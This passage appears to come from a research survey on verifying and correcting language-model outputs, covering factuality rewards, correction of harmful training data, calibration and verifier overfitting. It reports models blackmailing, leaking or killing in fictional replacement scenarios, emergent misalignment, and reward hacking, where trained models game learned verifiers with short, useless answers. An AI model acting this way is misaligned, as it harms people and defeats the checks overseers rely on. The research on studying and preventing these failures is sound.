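Training the generator on the verifier's findings can stop it from repeating a mistake, whereas abstaining only withholds the wrong answer from the user and revising at best repairs it. In the earlier example, a generator with 70% accuracy wrote 300 wrong drafts out of 1,000, and the verifier missed 60 of them. If training raised accuracy to 80% and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, it would miss 40 and flag 240 drafts for revision instead of 310.

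Training may also let a model do some of the checking itself. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes Verify, a method that trains models on examples that pair an answer with a written check of its validity. The method masks false statements so that the model doesn't learn to imitate them. On short factual questions, the trained models gave substantially fewer wrong answers and still answered most questions, with no outside check at run time.

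### From a verdict to a reward

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely. A verifier can supply the number. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. The procedure has five steps:

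1. Before training, the researchers choose real chatbot requests that call for facts and save up to ten web pages for each.
2. The model in training, Qwen3 8B or 4B, writes a group of answers to one request.
3. For each answer, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with the passages and assigns the reward.
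5. The training program compares each reward with the others in the group and adjusts the model's weights.

The comparison in the last step produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and becomes more likely, while each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward for that request.

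The verifier checks only for contradictions, so "I don't know" gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. Abstaining on everything would therefore maximise this reward. A second term prevents this by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, which includes answering questions it can get right. When this penalty was too weak, the model learned to avoid contradictions by writing very short, uninformative answers.

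The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. The middle column gives results with VeriScore as the reward, which is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges how helpful open-ended answers are.

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
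| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten skill tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

Both rewards reduced false statements, but VeriScore made the answers less helpful. A model can raise its share of supported claims by adding irrelevant facts or keeping to safe generalities. Under the binary reward, extra true sentences don't make up for a false one. Training with the binary reward cut the average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

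On PopQA, a set of factual questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the published rates imply that wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of the total after training, and right answers from about 20% to 18%. An ordinary leaderboard, which counts only right answers, would show a loss of two points. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the score would rise from −51 to −9. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

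The skill results are slightly inflated because Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the score on a skill test fell by more than 10%, so the same tests helped to choose the model and to evaluate it. The trained model's outputs also still needed checking, since 45.8% of the claims in its biographies were false.

### A reward for each sentence

A single reward for a whole answer doesn't identify the sentence that was wrong. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code*, score each sentence separately with a method called CorVer, published in May 2026. A small model extracts a subject and an object from the sentence, such as a person and a city. A program then counts how often the words for both occur close together in a saved copy of Wikipedia, and turns the count into a reward:

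- −0.3 if they never occur together;
- −0.1 for a count of 1 to 4;
- 0 for 5 to 19;
- +0.1 for 20 or more.

The count is an imperfect but informative clue to whether a sentence is true. People checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 23% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more.

Each word receives its sentence's reward plus two rewards for the whole response. The first is +2 if the final answer matches the reference and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is +1 if the response follows the required format and −1 if it doesn't. Two sentences in the same response can therefore push the weights in opposite directions.

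Accuracy rose after training in all 30 combinations of six models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and five question sets. The average gain on TriviaQA was 4.1 points. The table shows accuracy before and after training for four of the models.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.4 → 62.2 | 34.1 → 43.4 | 15.9 → 23.8 | 1.6 → 2.6 | 5.6 → 7.5 |
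| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 → 76.5 | 40.7 → 48.3 | 28.9 → 35.3 | 5.2 → 5.9 | 6.6 → 10.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.1 → 53.8 | 24.7 → 26.6 | 17.5 → 19.3 | 2.5 → 3.1 | 8.5 → 10.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.8 → 64.0 | 29.6 → 32.8 | 20.3 → 21.8 | 2.6 → 2.7 | 6.5 → 9.2 |

Not all of the improvement comes from Wikipedia. When Fan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only on the rewards for whole answers, it scored 71.3% on TriviaQA, slightly below its starting point. But it reached 34.6% on PopQA, so the sentence reward added less than a point there. Assigning the reward to particular sentences also mattered, since averaging the same sentence rewards over the whole answer gave an accuracy of only 72.9% on TriviaQA.

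CorVer also did better in 18 of 20 comparisons with four methods that use neural verifiers, and it trained several times faster. But the researchers lacked the resources to run those methods at full scale, so the comparisons are better evidence about efficiency than about which reward is best.

The count ignores how the subject and object are related. A sentence claiming that Indira Gandhi appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice would probably score well, because articles about the period mention both names. The method also helps least with obscure subjects, which models hallucinate about most. On PopQA, OLMo 2 13B gained 3.7 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and 9.0 points on the most popular quarter.

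CorVer and the binary reward also treat abstention in opposite ways. CorVer gives a refusal the same −1 as a wrong answer, so guessing always has the higher expected reward. After training, the Qwen3 models refused much less often, but the Llama models refused slightly more often. The accuracy figures show that the models gave more right answers, but not that they made fewer false statements.

### Correcting harmful examples

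A corrected training example gives a model a better answer to learn from, while a reward grades answers the model has already written. Training on corrected examples can also affect behaviour far from the subject of the correction. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In the experiment that named the phenomenon, a model trained to write insecure code also began to advocate harm to humans.

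Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tested whether removing such examples or correcting them works better. The training data combined 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with an equal number of ordinary chats. After this training, Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers to general questions 28.5% of the time, according to a judge model that counted only coherent answers. Epifano then selected 10%, 25% or 50% of the bad examples at random. In one condition, these examples were removed, and in the other, a second model replaced each bad answer with a corrected answer to the same question. Each figure below is the average misalignment rate over three training runs.

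| Share of bad examples selected | Deleted | Corrected | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% | −3.6 points | 0.10 |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% | −7.3 points | 0.033 |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% | −12.3 points | 0.002 |

At the 10% dose, three runs were too few to rule out chance. At 25%, answers to new medical questions also scored 12.9 points higher for quality, on a 100-point scale, with correction than with deletion. Correction again outperformed deletion with a different model, Gemma 4 12B, and with risky financial advice in place of medical advice.

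Several other comparisons were inconclusive. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples changed the misalignment rate by −1.7 points compared with leaving them in (95% confidence interval −5.4 to +2.0). Rewording the bad advice without correcting it changed the rate by +1.2 points (−1.0 to +3.3), which suggests but doesn't prove that the correct content matters, and not just the new wording. It is also unclear how much the corrections have to address the original questions. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding correct answers to other medical questions gave a rate of 23.1%, between the rates for deletion and correction. The difference between that rate and the rate for correction was statistically significant in the first three runs but not in three later ones.

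Epifano also tried to repair models that had already learned from the bad advice. Training them for 107 steps on corrected answers reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%. The same number of steps on correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well, reducing it to 2.5%, while ordinary chats reduced it only to 14.9%.

Corrective training scored 14.8 points higher on medical answer quality than training on ordinary chats, with an interval from +1.2 to +28.4. It easily passed the task non-inferiority test, which allowed it to be at most 5 points worse. But training on ordinary chats was also a repair, and the corrected model still scored 10.5 points lower than the original model had before it was trained on bad advice. Epifano didn't test whether the repair survives further training, or whether misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the harmful examples.

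### Checking the training material

If corrected examples can change behaviour this much, their quality matters. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) tested the value of checking training tasks before using them. A single model, Qwen 3.6-27B, writes the tasks, checks them and grades its own answers during training. It works from short guidance on subjects and threats, and from a Model Spec, which describes how the model should behave.

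The model writes tasks in pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether an agent has permission to act. For each task, it writes grading criteria and examples of good and bad answers. It then checks that the examples pass and fail as intended, that the criteria agree with the Model Spec, and that the task is hard enough that one of its own attempts fails. If a check fails, the model revises the task and submits it again. In the reinforcement learning version, the reward for an answer is the share of grading criteria it meets multiplied by the share of the Model Spec's sections it follows.

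The main test was Agentic Misalignment, a set of fictional scenarios in which an agent with email access learns that it faces replacement and may resort to blackmail, leaking or murder. Training reduced the average rate of these actions from 79.1% to 9.0%. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained on the first version of each task, before any feedback from the checks, the rate was 20.3%.

The whole increase came from blackmail, which rose from 26.7% to 61.0%, while leaking and murder stayed near zero. On a test of sycophancy, leaving out the checks made almost no difference (85.8% against 85.9%). The experiment removed all the checks and revisions together, so it can't show which reduced blackmail. The verifier was the same model that wrote the tasks, so the result is evidence for careful checking against a written standard, but not for checking against outside evidence.

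Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar effect at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They wrote conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma. As a last step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these conversations reduced its misalignment rate to about 1% on three tests of fictional dilemmas. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%. Correcting the training data can therefore have a large effect even when the model needs no correction loop afterwards.

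### Corrections that stay narrow

A trained correction reduces future errors only if it carries over to situations outside the training. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 dilemmas that closely resembled their tests. Although the model behaved well in every example, misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included better ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Yet training on these dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The training left the wider problem in place and made the original test less useful for detecting it.

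Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) of the advice conversations produced about the same test results as training on 85 million tokens of the dilemmas, and the model trained on the advice conversations also did better in the audits. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma, so the improvement had to carry over from the model's advice to its own actions. Another method, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, though that training also targeted harmlessness.

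Earlier training can also change what a model learns from corrections. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different Model Spec, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. Corrections that work on one model may therefore affect another differently.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) is more encouraging. Claude, working on its own, found training methods that improved benchmark scores for ten kinds of failure without reducing capabilities. But Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive training on other tasks, which a model in active development would go through. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey still described poor generalization as a common problem, with attempts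 to shape Claude's character often changing its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### The cost to calibration

Training can also make a model's confidence less informative. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

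calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, seven models had calibration errors between 0.02 and 0.07 before post-training and between 0.33 and 0.66 after it. Gemma 3 27B's error rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while its accuracy barely changed, from 49.4% to 47.8%. On a set of hard science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy. With confidence that high, a controller that answers whenever the model's confidence is above 0.8 would almost never abstain.

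Blending the weights from before and after post-training recovered much of the loss. One blend of Llama 3.1 8B answered 33.0% of the science questions correctly, compared with 29.1% for the fully trained model, and reduced the calibration error from 0.320 to 0.065. However, blends closer to the original model were more toxic.

Hu and colleagues compared complete post-training programmes, so their results don't show that a factual reward would do the same damage. The binary reward taught Qwen3-8B to abstain mainly on questions it would have got wrong, as a well-calibrated model should. Still, anyone who trains a generator this way should recheck the thresholds in its run-time loop. Training a separate corrector such as Aligner would not change the generator's calibration.

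### What a run-time loop still offers

Training can use only the evidence available at the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues relied on saved web pages, and Fan and colleagues on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A run-time loop can retrieve a guideline published that morning, a company's private records, or an obscure fact that training did little to teach.

The loop can also record each draft, the evidence, the verdict and the revision. This record makes it possible to count corrections and newly introduced errors separately, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit found 284 hallucinations in the first answers. The errors in the final answers included 26 hallucinations the loop hadn't resolved and 17 errors its corrections had introduced.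 The auditors could also trace 15 cases in which the verifier rejected a correct claim and the reviser made it wrong. Changing the model's weights leaves no comparable explanation of an individual answer.

A model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer substitute for a log of its searches and retrieved passages. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The log doesn't depend on the model writing its reasoning down.

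A run-time check is less useful, however, if it relies on the same verifier as the training. Suppose training removes 100 of the 300 errors in the first example, all of them detectable because the reward depended on this verifier. Accuracy rises to 80% as before, but the verifier detects only 140 of the 200 remaining errors. It misses 60, rather than the 40 in the more optimistic calculation, and its detection rate falls from 80% to 70%. It would miss even more if the model had learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. A run-time verifier that uses different evidence is more likely to detect the errors that training left behind.

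## Can the verifier tell right outputs from wrong ones?

Every action in the loop depends on the verifier's flag, but the four views rely on it in different ways. Correcting against outside evidence works only for errors that the evidence exposes. Abstaining also requires few false alarms, because each one withholds a correct answer. Training on verdicts requires them to stay accurate while the model learns to produce outputs that pass. The sceptics found that some models can't fix an error even when given exact feedback, but this applies only to errors the verifier has detected. If the verifier misses most errors, a better reviser will help little.

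### What each kind of verifier can miss

A verifier can detect an error only if the error conflicts with something the verifier consults.

| Verifier | What it consults | Errors it can detect | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program execution | The result of running code | Crashes and wrong outputs on the tested inputs | Faults that the tests don't reach, and code that solves the wrong problem |
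| Database lookup | A stored record | A wrong value for a listed item | Errors about unlisted items, or in wording the program can't read |
| Entailment | Retrieved passages | Claims that the passages contradict or don't support | False claims that a mistaken or irrelevant passage seems to support |
| Model as judge | Its own knowledge and any evidence supplied | Almost any kind, including poor reasoning | Misconceptions it shares with the generator |

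Execution and lookup give repeatable results that a person can trace, but they can check few of the claims in ordinary prose. Entailment models and judges can check far more, though they are subject to the shared errors that Kohli measured.

A verifier's detection rate also depends on whose drafts it checks. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, and that verifiers recognise correct answers more reliably on easier problems. A detection rate measured on a weak generator's drafts will therefore probably overstate the rate for a strong generator's drafts. This makes breaking even harder, since a more accurate generator already needs a more discriminating verifier.

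### Database checks in chemistry

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, measured detection and repair separately. They gave 528 questions about compounds and materials to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. A program extracts the checkable claims from each answer, such as a molecular formula or a formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). It then tries the cheapest check first:

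1. A syntax check tests whether a formula is well formed. This settled 40.9% of the checkable claims.
2. A lookup in a database such as PubChem tests whether the formula or crystal structure belongs to the named substance. This settled 48.7%.
3. A comparison with tabulated values tests properties such as formation energy. This settled the remaining 10.4%.
4. A quantum-mechanical calculation is the last resort, and the system never needed it.

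If a claim fails verification, the system gives the model the reference value and asks it to answer again. Polat and colleagues call this gated correction because the system retrieves a value only after a claim fails.

The models made no formula errors on well-known compounds, but 58% of their formulas for recently catalogued ones were wrong. Gated correction cut the overall error rate among the formulas the models stated from 22% to 4%. Nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen (46% to 1%) and DeepSeek (20% to 2%), because the other two models had fewer errors to correct.

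On formulas, the main advantage of gated correction over blanket retrieval, which puts reference facts into every prompt, is that it needs less than a third as many lookups. The comparison of their error rates is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Gated correction left 25% of answers wrong or without a formula the program could read, against 43% for blanket retrieval, but 65% of the unreadable answers under blanket retrieval contained the correct formula in wording the program didn't recognise. With a live PubChem lookup for each compound instead, only 0.2% of the stated formulas were wrong and 4.8% of answers had no readable formula. Live retrieval did badly on crystal structures and formation energies, where it found data for only about a fifth of the materials.

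When the verifier flagged an error, the models corrected it 80% to 97% of the time, whatever the kind of claim. Detection rates varied far more, from 19% to 94%. For formulas, the verifier detected 82% of the errors and the models repaired 97% of those. The formula from the first section, with false alarms left out, then predicts a remaining error rate of

22% × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 4.5%,

close to the 4% observed. For formation energies the detection rate was only 19%, and errors fell from 31% to 24%. If the verifier had detected 82% of these as well, then even the lowest repair rate, 80%, would have reduced them to about 11%.

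The program missed many errors for reasons unrelated to chemistry. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, but the loop corrected almost none of these errors because the model wrote its formulas with subscript characters that the program couldn't read.

Repair was easy because the flag included the correct answer. To test flags that don't include it, Polat and colleagues added a detector that asks a model the same question eight times and flags the answer if the responses disagree. It raised the detection rate for formation energies from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right after regeneration. The finding that detection is a bigger limit than repair therefore holds for verifiers that supply the missing fact.

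The researchers also compared their verifier with a strong language model that judged the claims without tools. The next table shows the share of wrong claims that each method detected and, in brackets, the share of its flags that were justified. These tests used saved answers, where wrong claims were easier to detect than inside the loop.

| Detector | Formulas | Formation energies |
|---|---|---|
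| Database verifier | 92% (51%) | 31% (55%) |
| Model judge | 71% (86%) | 53% (53%) |
| Disagreement among eight samples | 85% (40%) | 67% (36%) |

If 22% of the formulas were wrong, as in the main test, these figures imply a false alarm rate of about 25% for the database verifier and 3% for the judge. The judge would be the safer trigger for a reviser that had to work from memory. False alarms from the database verifier do less harm because a model that receives the correct formula rarely replaces it with a wrong one. In the main test, gated correction fixed 86 wrong formulas and broke 6 correct ones.

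Checking answers against an outdated reference can make correct answers wrong. In a test on 35 physical constants, the reference table gave the Sackur–Tetrode constant, which is used to calculate a gas's entropy, for an older standard pressure. Models that gave the modern value failed the check, and revision then changed correct answers to wrong ones. A confidence threshold meant to suppress doubtful flags didn't suppress any. When the test was rerun with the reference corrected, the number of correct answers spoiled for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 fell from five to zero.

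Band gaps, which help determine how well a material conducts electricity, caused the same problem on a larger scale. The database held calculated values, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts below measured ones. Of the 116 answers that failed the check, 107 were correct measured values. Once the researchers accepted either kind of value, the apparent error rate fell from 34.6% to zero.

A verifier can also check the wrong part of an answer. On 52 tasks such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, checking the formula alone left accuracy roughly unchanged (83% before and 80% after). Of 205 flags audited, 203 concerned claims irrelevant to the final answer. Adding a check on the calculated result raised accuracy to 90%, with most of the gain coming from Qwen.

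### Larger verifiers

For claims that no database covers, a common response to poor detection is to use a larger model as the verifier. In *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026), an 11-billion-parameter model answers multiple-choice science questions, many with pictures, by reasoning from retrieved text and citing it. A verifier then checks the citations. With an 8-billion-parameter (8B) verifier, 9.9% of the verifier's decisions were correct, and adding the checking stages raised answer accuracy by 4.3 points. With a 32B verifier, 52.5% were correct and accuracy rose by 16.7 points, from 70.4% to 87.1%.

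The definition of a "correct decision" partly explains how a verifier barely better than a coin toss could help so much. Rao and colleagues compared each verdict with a label that required a right answer, well-supported citations, and retrieved text that backed more than half of the reasoning. A verifier that accepted a right answer with poor citations would therefore count as mistaken. An 8B verifier that accepted almost everything could score 9.9% if few answers met all three conditions, though the paper doesn't report how often it accepted.

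The label can also make a verifier look better than it is. On a second test, of university-level questions, the 32B verifier agreed with the label 67.0% of the time. The retrieved text backed an average of 15.3% of the reasoning in those answers, so at most 31% of the answers could have had more than half of their reasoning backed. A verifier that rejected every answer would therefore have agreed with the label at least 69% of the time.

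When the 32B verifier rejected an answer, its feedback led to new searches and another attempt, up to a limit of three. Rejecting a correct answer therefore does little harm if the next attempt is also correct. The verifier also received the question and the pictures and gave its own answer, and its verdict could override the smaller model's. Some of the gain may therefore come from a larger model answering the question. How much is unknown, because Rao and colleagues don't report how accurate the 32B model would have been alone.

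Larger judges did worse in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, from November 2026. For each of 300 real-world claims, the researchers gave every judge the same evidence, a mix of human fact-checkers' notes and passages written for other claims. The judge could find the claim supported or refuted, or find the evidence conflicting or insufficient.

| Judge | Correct verdicts of 300 | Claims decided | Accuracy when it decided |
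|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |

The 27B Qwen judge did worse than the 9B one mainly because it more often labelled the evidence insufficient. For example, one claim named two men sentenced to eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge labelled the claim supported, as did the human fact-checkers, while the 27B judge labelled the evidence insufficient. The researchers had developed the instructions with the 9B model, so different wording might narrow the gap.

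Which Qwen judge is better depends on the penalty for an error. Among the cases each judge decided, the 9B got 153 right and 50 wrong, and the 27B got 118 right and 28 wrong. Under the earlier scoring rule for abstention, the 27B scores higher if the penalty is more than about 1.6 points.

Adding roles didn't solve the problem either. In a procedure called a Tribunal, two roles quote evidence for and against a claim, an auditor judges what each quotation establishes, and a program derives the verdict. With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal gave 164 correct verdicts, compared with 186 for the single judge. When the Tribunal's verdict replaced the judge's wherever the Tribunal reached a decision, the total rose to 195, about the same as the 196 from a majority vote of five readings by the same judge.

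The auditor's model largely determined the result. Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same result on 85% to 95% of the claims, even when different models had proposed the quotations. Using an auditor from another developer did not detectably increase independence. As single judges, the 27B Qwen and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

The researchers then removed the fact-checkers' notes and left only passages about other claims. The 9B judge still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, the 27B judge on 21 and the 9B Tribunal on 38. The Tribunal refuted a claim that a year of veganism saves 365 animals by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, so checking that it appeared in the source could not catch the mistake. Most of the verdicts reached without the notes matched the fact-checkers',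 perhaps because the models remembered the claims or because some of the passages were relevant after all.

### Recognising a fact without being able to state it

Models often recognise a correct fact that they can't produce, so checking from memory is more promising than the failures of self-correction might suggest. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this difference by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. They tested whether each model could state a fact, and whether it could accept a true version and reject a false one.

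The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to state the facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a much higher level.

A similar gap appears in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time. When asked to verify scores, it rejected 88% of wrong ones (its detection rate) and 20% of correct ones (its false alarm rate). If these rates held for its own answers, withholding every answer it rejected would leave 46% coverage and 87% selective accuracy. Its detection rate would probably be lower on its own answers, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores in this test, whereas a model already finds its own mistakes plausible. More reasoning didn't close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept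 both correct and incorrect statements.

Recognition is least reliable when a fact has changed. Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to a question they had already learned. The models began to state the new answer but still accepted the old one, because nothing in the training indicated that it was no longer true. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject the wrong song for a chart position if it had held that position a week earlier or later. A verifier working from memory might therefore approve a draft that names a former office-holder, an error that checking a dated document would reveal.

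### Selecting outputs that pass

These rates describe a verifier that checks one draft at a time. A system that keeps generating until a draft passes, or generates many and keeps the one with the highest score, also selects for the verifier's mistakes. Suppose every draft for a question is wrong, and the verifier accepts 20% of wrong drafts. If its verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one draft passes is 59% within four attempts and 89% within ten.

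Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, measured the effect of selection on short programs built from six arithmetic operations. A program's true reward was the share of eight test cases it passed. One verifier ran each candidate. They trained the other on 1,000 scored programs per task to estimate the reward from a program's operations without running it.

A single random program had an average true reward of 0.079. Choosing among 2,048 candidates by executing them raised this to 0.831. When the learned verifier chose instead, true reward peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, while the verifier's own score for its choices kept rising. With 16 candidates, the learned verifier's choices had 64% of the true reward of those chosen by execution, but with 2,048 they had 13%.

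Random error in the verifier would not cause such a fall. Reddy and Karmakar show that if the verifier's score P and the true quality G are standardised, jointly normal variables with correlation ρ, the expected quality of the highest-scoring candidate is

E[G] = ρ · E[max P].

With ρ = 0.5, selection achieves half the gain of a perfect verifier, but quality still rises with each extra candidate. Quality can fall only if the verifier systematically overrates some pattern, which then becomes more common among the highest-scoring candidates.

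The fall did not occur in a larger set of about 10 billion possible programs, where results with a weak learned verifier levelled off instead of falling significantly, and those with a stronger one kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. Results for language models judging real code without running it were between these cases. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose from two solutions to a programming problem, its choice scored 83.5% as much as the better one. When it chose from 32, its choice scored 72.9% as much as the best. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 85.5% and 82.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

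A judge can overrate solutions that were not written to fool it. In each set of 32 ordinary solutions, Reddy and Karmakar found the one that their judge, Haiku, overrated most. Haiku's scores for these solutions exceeded the true rewards by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instructed a model to write deceptive code, Haiku underrated that code by an average of 0.21, partly because most of it was correct.

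### Remedies for overfitting to a verifier

One remedy is to test some of the selected outputs with a sound method and retrain the verifier on the results. Reddy and Karmakar tried this while training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write code, using a learned verifier's score as the reward.

| How the verifier learned during training | Final true reward |
|---|---|
| It never changed | 0.063 |
| It learned from a language model's judgements | 0.288 |
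| It learned from test results on 10% of outputs | 0.397 |
| Actual tests supplied the reward instead | 0.460 |

With the fixed verifier, true reward reached 0.617 and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing very short, useless programs that the verifier still scored well. Retraining the verifier on a small sample of real results prevented most of the damage, although each result comes from a single run.

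Simpler remedies were less effective. Giving a judge model a record of its earlier mistakes made its scores less accurate. Rescaling the scores to match true rewards improved them on average, which would help a system set a threshold for abstaining. But rescaling keeps the candidates in the same order, so it can't help the system select a better one.

Another remedy is to change the questions used in the check. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) checked written specifications of old business software against the code. Each probe is a question about what the program does, with a reference answer taken from the code. A language model answers from the specification alone, and failed probes guide the next revision. The researchers revised specifications for 15 programs seven times, then scored them on 911 questions that the reviser had never received.

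The specifications scored on average 0.1 points higher on the probes used for revision than on the unseen questions when each round used fresh probes, and 3.7 points higher when every round used the same probes. Measuring progress on the reused probes would therefore have overestimated it.

However, reusing the probes did not produce worse specifications. Agreement on the unseen questions rose from 58.7% to 90.8% with reused probes and to 88.5% with fresh ones. Erata and colleagues caution that the 3.7-point gap could also reflect differences in what the two sets of questions cover. They ran each version only once, so the results support keeping a separate set of questions for measurement more strongly than using fresh probes for revision.

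Using unseen questions also can't correct for a judge that marks answers wrongly. An expert compared the judge's verdicts with the source code and agreed with 93 of 120 for the initial specifications and 109 of 120 for the final ones. The expert also checked 30 of the edits and found that five introduced false claims.

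## What the loop costs in accuracy, coverage and compute

Even with an accurate verifier, the loop's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits. Revision makes some correct answers wrong, abstention withholds others, every check takes computation and time, and a corrected text may lose detail or read worse than the draft. Each of these effects needs to be measured against its own baseline.

| Cost | What to count | Baseline |
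|---|---|---|
| Broken answers | Right drafts that revision makes wrong | The same drafts, released unchanged |
| Withheld answers | Right answers that the system replaces with an abstention | The same model before it could abstain |
| Computation and delay | Tokens, calls and seconds, including the verifier's | The same model with equal compute and no loop |
| Lost completeness or style | True claims that disappear, and readers' preferences | The original draft, and the facts a good answer needs |

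Net accuracy, which the formula in the first section gives, can hide broken and withheld answers if repairs elsewhere make up for them.

### Releasing the draft or revising it

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical systems that each raise accuracy by three points. The first corrects 3% of drafts and introduces no errors, so it should revise every draft. The second corrects 13% but makes another 10% wrong, so it would gain far more if it could identify which drafts to leave unchanged.

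The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question from memory, then revise its answer using five Wikipedia passages found by a search. They graded each draft and its revision to count how often revision corrected a wrong answer and how often it made a correct answer wrong. On 25,870 held-out questions, revision corrected between 9.3% and 13.4% of drafts, depending on the search method, and turned just over 3% from right to wrong. Reranking the search results increased the corrections but did not reduce the new errors.

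They then trained a policy to decide whether to revise the draft before any revision is written. The policy, a fine-tuned copy of the same model, reads the question, the draft and the passages. It estimates the probability that revision would correct a wrong answer and the probability that it would make a right answer wrong. The system revises only if the first probability exceeds the second by more than a threshold, which the researchers chose using separate questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

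| Search method | Always release | Always revise | Policy: draft or revision | Perfect choice: draft or revision | Policy: draft or fresh answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (by meaning) | 47.4 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 57.1 |
| Keyword | 47.4 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Keyword, reranked | 47.4 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 61.1 |

The policy scored 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than always revising. It allowed at least 94% of the repairs, but also 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions. A similar model that predicted only whether the draft was right achieved much of this gain. Predicting the effect of revision added 0.2 to 0.7 points, which was statistically significant for only one search method. Asking Llama whether its draft was true gained less than 0.1 points.

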